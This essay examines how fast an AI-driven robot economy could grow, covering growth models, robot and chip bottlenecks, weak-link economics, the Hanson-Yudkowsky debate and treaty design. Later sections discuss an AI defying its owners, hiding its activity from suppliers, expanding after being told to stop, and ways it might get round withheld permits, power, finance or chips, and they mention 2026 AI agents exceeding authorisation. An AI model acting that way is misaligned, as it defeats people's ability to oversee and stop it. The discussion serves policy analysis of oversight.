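
Binder's simplest calculation leaves the existing economy alone and adds a second one beside it. Investors spend a fixed share of the country's output, *s*, on factories staffed entirely by robots, and the factories reinvest everything they make. Their capital, *K*, then grows according to

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

where *g* is the Von Neumann growth rate and *Y* is the output of the existing economy, which stays constant. Total output has doubled once the robot factories produce as much as everything else. If each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, this takes

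ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) ÷ *g*

years. Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit for *s*, because that is the share of output the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing. Most of the rest consists of things a robot factory can't use, such as haircuts. At 13 percent, the economy doubles in about five years.

If investors put in only 0.1 percent of world output, the economy still doubles in about twelve years. The investment is 130 times smaller, but the robot factories double roughly once a year, so they make up the difference in about seven years. The 0.1 percent is about a tenth of the share of world output spent on AI chips and data centres in 2026, so one very rich company could start the process without a national effort.

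This calculation assumes that investors can buy whatever equipment they need. If the country makes only a few thousand large milling machines a year, the first investors can buy them, but more spending after that mostly raises the price.

### The fastest route

To account for such shortages, Binder divided the economy into 71 industries and had a computer find the fastest route to the maximum-growth mix. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and which industries to expand. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and investment can use only the output left after operations, repairs and consumption. The model assumes that consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels.

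Most of the path depends little on what the planner ultimately wants to produce. According to the turnpike theorem from growth economics, the best plan over a long enough period is to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there as long as possible, and switch to the desired product only near the end. Drivers similarly go out of their way to reach a motorway. Whether the goal is tanks for a government or chips for an AI, the plan would begin with machinery and metals.

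Industries grow at such different speeds that the economy has no single doubling date. Machinery and metal production double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, which supply electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries. They are already large, so the planner has less spare output to redirect to them, and power plants need a lot of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder measures the economy's growth by the output of utilities.

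| Output of utilities | Present plant hours, free labour | Present plant hours, robots and computing at a cost | Emergency hours, robots and computing at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In the last column, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its maximum growth rate.

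These figures assume that new equipment and buildings start work immediately. Binder thinks an average wait of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, based on half a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment. He also looked at what happens if people let the planner reinvest only part of the economy's output. The next table shows how long the first doubling of utilities takes at emergency hours.

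| Largest share of output reinvested | No wait | Half-year wait | One-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70 percent | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30 percent | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. The second doubling takes another 2.3 years if half of output is reinvested and the wait is half a year. Utilities need more than ten years to quadruple their output if 30 percent is reinvested and the wait is one year.

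Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings doesn't help much either. Binder let the planner demolish houses, shops and offices and reuse their components. Even when the planner recovered every component, which is unrealistic, this saved a few months at most, because people were still using most of the buildings and a house contains little that a factory needs.

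The four-to-five-year range assumes a planner who makes no mistakes. Real investors would have to guess which industries would run short, and some would guess wrong. The planner also runs every plant day and night from the start, when there are almost no robots to work the night shift. If plants kept their present hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even if nobody had to wait for a building. But companies may have built a lot of automated industry before AI can do every job, which would give the planner a better starting point.

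At first, the change might look like an ordinary investment boom with high inflation. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories.

### AI-directed human labour

Those people could be more productive if an AI directed their work. Forethought's estimate of a tenfold gain in output is based on three factors, and there is little evidence for any of them.

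The first factor is a doubling of output per worker. Forethought cites two studies of mostly manual jobs, in which workers three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 and 1.9 times as much as the average. In a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is that productive. To double output per worker, an AI with a camera and an earpiece would have to make the average employee slightly more productive than these top workers. Forethought also cites a study that measured performance in dollars and found a 25-fold difference between the median worker and one three standard deviations above, so the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

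The second factor is a tripling of output from running firms better. Three papers imply that firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. But, as Forethought acknowledges, some of these firms are more productive because they own better equipment, which advice can't supply. Binder assumes a much smaller gain from better management, about one-sixth.

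The last factor is a doubling of the manual workforce as office workers lose their jobs to AI and move to factories and building sites. Forethought cites no study for this. The new workers would also need machines to work with, or at least a second shift on existing ones.

The factors multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. Some of the gain may be counted twice, because good workers are part of what makes a firm well run. Forethought's estimate for AI-run robot factories starts from the same doubling and tripling, which would give a factor of six, but Forethought lowers it to between two and four because new factories are hard to build quickly.

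Forethought's forum summary of the argument suggests that the tenfold increase could happen "within a few years". That would be about as fast as Binder's fully automated economy, which takes almost five years to raise energy output eightfold in its fastest case. Human workers could produce somewhat more from the same energy by wasting less, but producing ten times as much steel and concrete would require new power plants and mines. A smaller gain is more plausible and would still be useful. If AI direction raised workers' output by half, for instance, they could contribute more to the first robot factories while robots were still scarce.

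### How soon could there be enough robots?

In Binder's fastest case, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. The robots run day and night, so they work as many hours as roughly 80 million people.

Denain and Rivière (2026) made a separate estimate, starting from factories and parts, in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. They supposed that robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money was no obstacle. They assumed that ordinary human managers and workers would run the expansion, and left out robots that help build robots.

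A first estimate comes from past jumps in demand for other complicated goods. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production went from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. If growth in robot production sped up by as much, factories could make 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, compared with about 16,000 in 2025.

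The second method gave lower numbers. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, though Western firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. It would take 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them, which is a modest workforce for such an important industry.

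Gears are scarcer. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each large joint of a robot needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that trades speed for force. The humanoid in the report needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. Cameras, bearings and batteries are much less scarce. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* also finds that suppliers of many of the most expensive parts are only beginning to prepare for mass production.

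| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Judgement of Denain and Rivière |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer production expands aggressively |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well |

The middle row assumes that reducer output could grow at least tenfold in about three years. Denain and Rivière argue that this is feasible because the gears need micrometre accuracy but no clean rooms, and because Chinese manufacturers are already expanding fast. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would reduce the number of robots that could be built. The world could reach about Binder's 20 million robots soon after 2030 if it made 5 to 10 million a year, but would fall well short at 1.5 to 3 million a year.

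Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reached a far higher estimate of robot production based on the weight of cars made each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms. If car factories could make half that total weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks production could reach that level in under five years. But a billion robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times present output, and converted car factories don't make them.

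One of his readers objected on similar grounds, arguing that materials and parts delay production more often than the factory itself does, and that a car tolerates much larger errors than a robot with hundreds of moving joints. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Todd also allows for long delays. He calculates that without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if production doubled every year. He guesses that a superintelligence could manage the expansion two to ten times faster than people have managed similar ones, but he has no data for this.

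Companies' own targets are a poor guide to how long this would take. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* describes an Agility Robotics factory in Oregon that could build more than 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière put its actual output at 150 to 500.

### Could chips be the slowest link?

Reducers would limit the number of robots, but a shortage of advanced chips would limit the AI's own growth. The AI could end up with many mines and power plants but little more computing power than it started with.

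Readers raised this problem in comments on the first part of Binder's series. One had long thought that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips would probably be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small share of capital, and that if chip factories take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them at once. The reader was not convinced that extra spending could expand such a complex industry quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder conceded that he had not investigated chips in detail and that a shortage could be hidden inside one of his broader sectors.

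ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light show how that could happen. Today's most advanced fabs can't work without them. ASML makes fewer than 100 a year, according to the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by Wallstreetcn (2026). At about $300 million each, that is less than $30 billion a year, or roughly 3 percent of what the world spends on AI chips and data centres.

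Binder's planner never runs short of EUV machines. It can order extra ones as easily as forklifts, from American factories that don't make them.

#### Why a fab takes so long

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, describes the delays in expanding chip production. A leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. An EUV machine arrives 12 to 18 months after the order, and assembling and installing it takes seven to nine months. A silicon wafer then goes through thousands of steps, which can take months, before anyone knows which of its chips work. Leading-edge fabs have historically needed another one to two years to raise the share of working chips to a good level.

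An AI could analyse each failure much faster than people do, but the engineer doubts it could avoid making the wafers. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, for reasons that neither simulations nor sensors capture. Some faults appear only when a fab is producing a thousand wafers a day.

These delays add up when suppliers must expand too. Suppose the company that makes a lens for EUV machines needs two years to build a new plant. ASML could then take five months to assemble the extra machines, and the fab could take three months to install them and another three to process the first wafers. Even if the fab was built in the meantime, the extra chips would arrive almost three years after the decision to make them.

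The engineer predicts that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in leading-edge chip capacity from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. Robots would add almost nothing, since leading-edge fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs.

The engineer calls this forecast a guess, and it covers only the next two to three years. Even a fab that an AI started building on the first day would contribute little by then, so the forecast is of little use for predicting the fifth or tenth year. An AI might also find ways to shorten the steps. The engineer lists developments that would change their mind, including ASML tripling its output within two years.

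Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify a different bottleneck, a shortage of skilled people. The engineer thinks companies could train enough technicians fairly quickly and that the industry is held back by equipment. An AI that could do the work of chip engineers and technicians would remove much of the problem if Negele and his colleagues are right, but not if the engineer is. Their calculated limit is loose in any case. They conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to allow more than 10<sup>36</sup> operations in total by 2034, which is what about a trillion eight-chip servers could do in a year at the speed Binder assumes.

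The history of the chip industry gives some support to the sceptics. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that the industry has used its own better hardware to improve itself for decades. It has grown faster than the world economy, but without the acceleration that explosive growth requires. But people did the work throughout, so we can't tell from this record what would happen once they were no longer needed.

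#### What the shortages of 2026 suggest

The AI boom has already tested how chip suppliers respond when customers will spend almost anything. In 2026, one of the scarcest products was high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly. The founder of SemiAnalysis said it takes about four times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory, and expected the shortage to halve smartphone shipments. Zhao, of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, said the shortage could last for years because new capacity takes time to build and qualify, according to The Edge Singapore.

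Digitimes reported a forecast that the memory market would grow from $151 billion in 2025 to $464 billion in 2026. Memory makers could not have tripled their fabs in a year, so higher prices probably account for much of the increase. This fits Binder's prediction that an industrial boom would raise prices before it raised output.

Suppliers are expanding, too. A sales executive at VAT, which makes components for chipmaking equipment, told Reuters that growth was coming faster than expected (*China's Chipmaking Capacity Strained by Accelerating AI Boom*, 2026). ASML has announced plans to make more lithography machines, but power and building permits are the harder limits, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's newsletter *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*.

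Electrical equipment is also in short supply. Data centres need large transformers to lower the voltage of grid power, and TechSoda's *The Semiconductor Supercycle* cites waits of 24 to 30 months for them. The SemiAnalysis founder thinks developers can get around the grid by generating their own power, for example with fuel cells. He expects EUV machines to set the final limit on AI computing, some time after 2028. Both could be right, since the main obstacle can be power this year and chips later.

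#### How much a chip shortage would matter

Suppose leading-edge chips doubled every four years while the rest of an automated economy doubled every year. After four years, the rest of the economy would be 16 times as large, but the AI would have only twice as many chips. With returns to research of 0.7, its effective compute would eventually grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with sevenfold if chips doubled every 1.2 years. Better chip designs would raise both figures. The AI could still become much more capable, but its factories would contribute little to that for a long time.

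An AI might not need the most advanced chips, however. Another reader of Binder's series suggested that EUV machines might be hard to produce in large numbers, but that industry could expand production of older kinds of chip much more easily. SMIC already makes AI chips without the newest equipment, though they are less advanced than Nvidia's. An AI with plenty of robots and power plants could build many more fabs of that kind, though each calculation would use more electricity.

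## Which human contributions could it do without?

A shortage of people could slow an AI's growth if some of the work still needed them, just as a shortage of chips could slow it even if machines did all the work. Binder's doubling times assume that none of the work needs people, but many economists expect the last few human jobs to hold back everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to this point.

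### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential. In their model, machines can fully replace people within a task, but extra output from one task can't fully make up for a shortage in another. A car plant with ten times as many windscreens still needs an engine for each car. Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks "weak links" because total output depends mostly on them.

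How much it depends on them is a matter of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. At an elasticity of 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like windscreens and engines. At 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. The January 2026 version of the model uses 0.5, at which total output is

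*Y* = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub> + …)

where *Y*<sub>1</sub>, *Y*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the outputs of the tasks. If there are two tasks and each has an output of 2, total output is 1. Ten times as much of the first task raises the total to 1.8, and an unlimited amount raises it only to 2.

Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machinery typically put the elasticity of substitution near 0.5. Spending on computers also suggests a value below 1. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on whatever becomes plentiful. The share of American business income that pays for the use of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computers became vastly more powerful.

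Weak links seem to limit the gains from partial automation. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of the economy. Output would rise by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, but by only 18 percent at 0.3, the value in the March 2026 version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* These figures apply if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain at 0.3 would be about 48 percent.

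Jones and Tonetti assume in their projections that automation spreads gradually. Machines improve faster than people, so they take over more tasks, and some of the extra output funds research that improves the machines further. In the January version, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would have been with steady growth. If AI also gave research a one-time productivity boost of 25 percent, the gain by 2040 would be 22 percent.

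The March version has two scenarios. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The slow start does not depend on people keeping some tasks permanently. In the January version, the first 75 years were almost the same whether machines eventually took over every task or left 3 percent to people. The pace of automation matters far more, but Jones and Tonetti have weak evidence for it. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did in past decades, a method they call "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as they measured, their minimum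 estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the same assumption. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

### If one task in twenty stays human

Binder replies that a few tasks that machines couldn't do would matter less than people think, because everyone who lost other work could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or by about 4.3 doublings, before it needed more workers. He expects machines could probably do the last tasks by then.

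Binder's figure requires only that workers can change jobs, not that one task can substitute for another. The table applies Jones and Tonetti's equations to an economy in which people at first do every task and machines then gain unlimited capacity in 95 percent of them.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
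| 0 | No change | 20 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output doesn't rise if the freed workers stay idle, and rises exactly twentyfold if they move to the remaining tasks. Any substitution between tasks raises both limits. All these figures assume that people are equally good at every task.

Jones and Tonetti's projections also let workers move, so worker movement does not explain why they are so slow. In their historical scenario, machines at first take over about 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year. They estimate that people still did 19 percent of all tasks in 2023. At that initial rate, people's share would take nearly 80 years to fall to 5 percent. In the computer scenario, the rate starts at 4 percent, and the same fall would take about 33 years. Both rates rise over time, so the fall would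 be faster than these figures suggest, but in the historical scenario it would still take decades. Binder starts from an AI that can already do people's cognitive work and asks what would follow, so a reader can accept both his growth rates and Jones and Tonetti's doubts about how soon such an AI will arrive.

Even with such an AI, the twentyfold figure would be too high if the freed workers couldn't do the remaining tasks. For example, if the last human job in industry was repairing the machines that print advanced chips, a lorry driver would need training before taking it. If training doubled the number of qualified technicians only every four years, chip production could double no faster, however many people were looking for work.

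It also matters which tasks stay human. Jones and Tonetti's examples include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the electrical work has much to do with building factories. Binder says an automated economy would grow just as fast whether or not AI could replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. He measures physical output, while Jones and Tonetti measure total income, much of which people spend on services. Steel production could therefore double every year while total income grew far more slowly. For an AI trying to make more chips, physical output is the more relevant measure.

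If the remaining tasks proved essential to industry, growth would be fast for a few years and then slow sharply. After the twentyfold expansion, output could grow only as fast as the workforce and its productivity grew. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by about 0.5 percent a year.

Whoever did those last tasks would be in a strong position. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do some essential tasks, almost all income eventually goes to workers, because whatever machines do becomes so cheap. Full automation instead shrinks workers' share, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) also found in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The owners of an almost fully automated industry, or an AI in charge of it, would therefore have good reason to automate the last jobs too.

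### Could one AI project supply itself?

An AI project that automated all its own jobs would still depend on its suppliers and the people who worked for them. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blogs whether a single project could escape this dependence and outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

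Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and was trying to use such tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

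Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team was bound to fall short because it got nearly all its progress from outside. If a project produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 percent better speeds it up by only 0.5 percent. If it produced 90 percent, the same improvement would speed it up by 45 percent. To advance faster than the rest of the world, a project therefore has to do its suppliers' work itself, so that it can improve that too.

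Yudkowsky's example was advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. They could make their own parts and solar cells from whatever material was nearby, so their owner might need nothing from the outside economy. But he doubted that anyone would become that self-sufficient in one step. A machine might make 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". By the time one country had machines that needed no imports, its rivals would probably have machines that needed only a few.

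Hanson doubted the goal of self-sufficiency. In a 1999 essay that he quoted in the debate, he argued that futurists tend to imagine small, self-sufficient groups because our ancestors lived that way, whereas modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. Isolated groups have become more capable over time, but trading groups remain far ahead. He pointed out that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anybody wants to build one there.

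So far, the AI industry looks more like Hanson's picture. Even the leading developers depend on companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML for their chips. But Hanson's argument is mostly about whether trade or self-sufficiency is more productive. An AI could trade with everyone for as long as it was profitable, while building enough industry of its own to survive if the trade stopped. That industry could serve this purpose even if it were slow and wasteful.

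Hanson also pointed out that automating production doesn't require anyone to produce everything in one place. Different groups could each automate one part of the work and sell to the others. The world economy might then need no human labour, even though no single AI could supply everything it needed. The AI that ran the mines would depend on the AI that ran the chip factories, and on whoever controlled that AI.

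Yudkowsky replied that automating one step among many brings only a small benefit, because the process can't run at full speed while people do the others. The greatest benefit, he argued, comes from automating the last human step. He still expected automation to increase gradually, with fewer operators in charge of larger systems.

### The self-sufficiency threshold

The debate implies that an AI could do without people only once machines could run power plants, mines and chip factories unaided, along with the transport and repairs they depend on. Until then, an AI that lost human cooperation would lose its supply of electricity and chips.

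If people stopped helping, the AI might not lose everything at once. A gas power plant would stop soon after its fuel deliveries did, while solar panels could keep producing electricity for years. If a tenth of the AI's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years. The AI would have that long to finish automating chip production, but only if it still had electricity and found another way to do the work people had been doing.

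An AI would need less industry to survive than to grow. At the same failure rate, it would have to make a tenth of its present number of chips each year to maintain that number, and eleven times as many to double it in a year. Even the smaller output would require every kind of material and machine used to make chips, though older designs might require fewer kinds.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also notes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. Jones is worried about people who might use AI to attack a bank or a laboratory, but the same would be true of an AI's own industry. People could stop it from making chips by disabling something it needed and couldn't replace, without having to disable every mine and factory.

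Before it crossed the threshold, an AI could still get by if only some people stopped cooperating. It could buy from another country if one refused to sell to it. It could also pay well, or hide what the supplies were for. Being below the threshold would therefore limit an AI most if most of the world had agreed to stop supplying it.

### Who gives the orders, and who agrees to them?

Crossing the threshold would not by itself end human control. A company or government could own an industry that needed no workers and decide what it built and where. The owners would have agreed to the expansion, but the people living near the new mines might not have.

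Binder worries about what would happen to those people. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and often do. Binder fears that full automation could put every government in that position. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because the same machines can build hospitals as easily as weapons, and he expects the main obstacles to a good outcome to be political. In their podcast on AI and the physical world, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in an industrial explosion. Even if a rival built human-level AI first, such a state could still overtake it in building factories.

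Owners could also remain formally in charge while losing track of what their industry was doing. If the industry doubled every year, it would quadruple during a two-year planning inquiry. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a more extreme case, in which digital copies of human researchers run 10,000 times faster than people and do more than a year's work in an hour. Distance also makes oversight harder. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and an inspector would take months.

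Speed is the easier of these problems to fix, because the owners could make the industry pause. If an industry that doubled its output every year stopped for one month in twelve while people checked what it had built, its doubling time would rise only to about 13 months. The inspections would help only if people could understand what they were looking at, and the owners would have to accept falling slightly behind anyone who skipped them.

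The remaining possibility is that an AI keeps expanding after the people with authority over it tell it to stop. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with goals unlike ours would do this if it gained a decisive lead over everyone else. In his made-up scoring, such an AI gets 10 for sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. His conclusion depends on the AI's goals and the size of its lead, and Hanson disputed that any one project would get so far ahead. Hanson also pointed out that most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of peace and property, where winners seldom use their gains to hurt losers. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, so developers can't assume that an AI will obey them.

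An AI could defy its owners long before it could do without them. While it still depended on them, it would need to hide what it was doing from the people who supplied it, or persuade them to keep supplying it. Once it no longer needed their help, people who wanted to stop it would have to use force.

### Where people could intervene

Until then, people could slow or stop an expansion by withholding something it needs. The table lists the main things they could withhold and some ways an AI could get round losing them.

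| What people could withhold | What would stop | How the AI or its owners might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for mines, factories and data centres | Construction at that site | Build in another state or country |
| Grid connections | Grid power for new sites | Generate power on site |
| Finance | Projects that need outside money | Reinvest the industry's own output |
| Advanced chips and the machines that print them | Much of the growth in computing power | Make larger numbers of older chips |

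Most of these measures would affect only new construction. A government that refused a permit for a second data centre would leave the first one running. To shut down an existing site, the government would have to cut off its electricity or send people in. A site with its own power plant could keep running after being disconnected from the grid.

Outside finance might be the first human contribution the factories could do without. In Binder's simplest model of the transition, the robot factories' own investment matches that of outside investors after one doubling time, or about a year. If the investors then withdrew, the factories would at first expand half as fast as before, but their growth would soon pick up again. Shortages of machinery would slow the real process, so the factories would need outside money for longer.

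Chips would probably give people influence for longer than anything else on the list, because fabs can't print the most advanced ones without ASML's machines. The Dutch government could therefore slow the growth of advanced computing almost everywhere. This would affect an AI much less if it already had many chips or could manage with older ones.

Governments can also restrict the AI itself. According to Binder, the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, within days of its release, because of its hacking abilities. In that case the government was dealing with an American company it could easily identify and contact. Export controls would be harder to apply to an AI that people had already copied to data centres in several countries.

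### Would anyone hold back?

Binder believes that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but almost certainly not prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another state, which would also collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave them up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and AI. Any country that did so would become far richer within a few years, so the temptation would never go away, and Binder concludes that some country would give in to it.

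Military stakes would add to the pressure. When an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill discuss how twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. A government that believed this might build as fast as it could, even if it would prefer everyone to go slowly.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but concludes that high confidence is unwarranted. One of the main open questions it lists is how strictly governments would regulate AI.

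In the 2008 debate, Hanson warned that talk of a race can help start one. If each side believes the other is set on total victory, each will refuse to share technology or tolerate dissent at home, and the belief comes true. He added that governments are bad at guessing which technological races they can win and overestimate the advantage of being first. Yudkowsky answered that the danger came from the technology, whatever people called it. He thought a lead in AI would naturally grow until the winner took everything, and that preventing this would take a special effort.

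Hanson's warning is a good reason for governments to check whether their rivals are racing. But the difficulty Binder describes would remain, because even two governments that wanted to go slowly would each have to worry that the other was building in secret. Yudkowsky saw the same problem for research teams that agreed to share their discoveries, since each team would have to trust the others not to keep the best trick for themselves.

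Binder's argument is strongest against countries that hold back alone. Restraint would no longer put a country at a disadvantage if the country could check that its rivals were also holding back, and if cheating left the cheater worse off. An enforceable agreement is meant to create these conditions.

Whether such an agreement could work depends largely on how soon inspectors would notice cheating. Suppose two countries with equal industries promise not to expand them, and one secretly starts doubling its own every year. It would have 1.4 times as much industry as the other after six months, and four times as much after two years. If inspectors discovered the expansion within six months, the honest country would still have time to respond.

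Heavy industry is easier to inspect than software. Steel mills, power plants and chip factories are large, take months or years to build, and show up in satellite pictures. Inspectors could also count the chipmaking machines that ASML ships. But a better training algorithm can fit on a memory stick. An agreement that covered only factories would leave countries free to race in software, and the resulting AI might help them build factories faster once the agreement broke down.

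Countries would also need a reason to stay in the treaty. In the 2008 debate, Hanson observed that firms with large shares in one another mind less when a competitor wins, and Yudkowsky listed binding agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects among the things that would leave competitors more equal. A treaty could similarly give every member a share of what the automated industry produced. This would reduce the temptation to leave, especially for countries with little chance of winning a race.

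The agreement could limit how much new capacity each member added in a year, or require a halt for inspections, rather than ban automated industry. Members would give up less under a limit on growth than under a ban, because they would still grow rich, though more slowly.

International limits on self-replicating industry would be easiest to enforce in the first few years, when electricity output would still be growing fairly slowly and the new factories would need scarce machine tools and chips from outside. Once industry was doubling every year and could make its own tools, inspectors would have far less time to detect violations, and other countries would have few supplies left to withhold.

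## What physical limits would it meet, on Earth and in space?

An industry that no longer needed people would still need energy, including energy to build its power plants. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its output went into making more panels, and nothing else limited production, the stock of panels would grow by a tenth a day and double in about a week. An industry that ran on those panels couldn't keep doubling any faster.

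In general, the growth rate can't exceed 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time, so the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.69*T*.

### A power supply that copies itself

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated how long each sector of a robot economy would take to produce enough to replace its own capital and the capital its suppliers use. If the economy ran on present-day solar farms, electricity would be by far the slowest sector, at about 1.6 years, compared with 19 days for steel and 29 days for machine tools. The economy couldn't double in less than about 13 months.

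Solar farms are slow partly because manufacturers build panels to survive 25 years outdoors, and durability is worth little in an industry that doubles every few months. Binder therefore designed a system that lasts one year and uses as little material as possible:

- **Panels:** A plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.
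- **Storage:** Iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal to store energy and let the metal rust to release it.
- **Transmission:** Aluminium lines on steel towers, with converters that raise the voltage for long distances.

The film alone would take just over a day to generate the energy used to make it. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the whole system would take about ten days, because most of the energy needed to build it would go into the wires, towers and converters. If making every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the whole system would take about three days.

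Those ten days leave out the factories. A smelter that runs for decades makes so much aluminium that the energy spent on building it hardly matters. But in an industry that doubled every two weeks, the average smelter would be about three weeks old and would have made very little. The faster the industry grew, the more energy its factories would add to the cost of each panel. For the version with storage and long lines, the growth rate per day has to satisfy

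*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

where 10.4 days is the payback time without factories and 154*g* is what the factories add. The solution is 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. The time it takes to build the factories raises this to 16.

Binder repeated the calculation for systems with and without storage and long transmission lines, and with delays of up to 12 days at each step in the supply chain. The shortest possible doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month. Large errors in the factory estimates would not change the result much. If factories took ten times as much energy to build, the 13-day doubling time would become 31 days.

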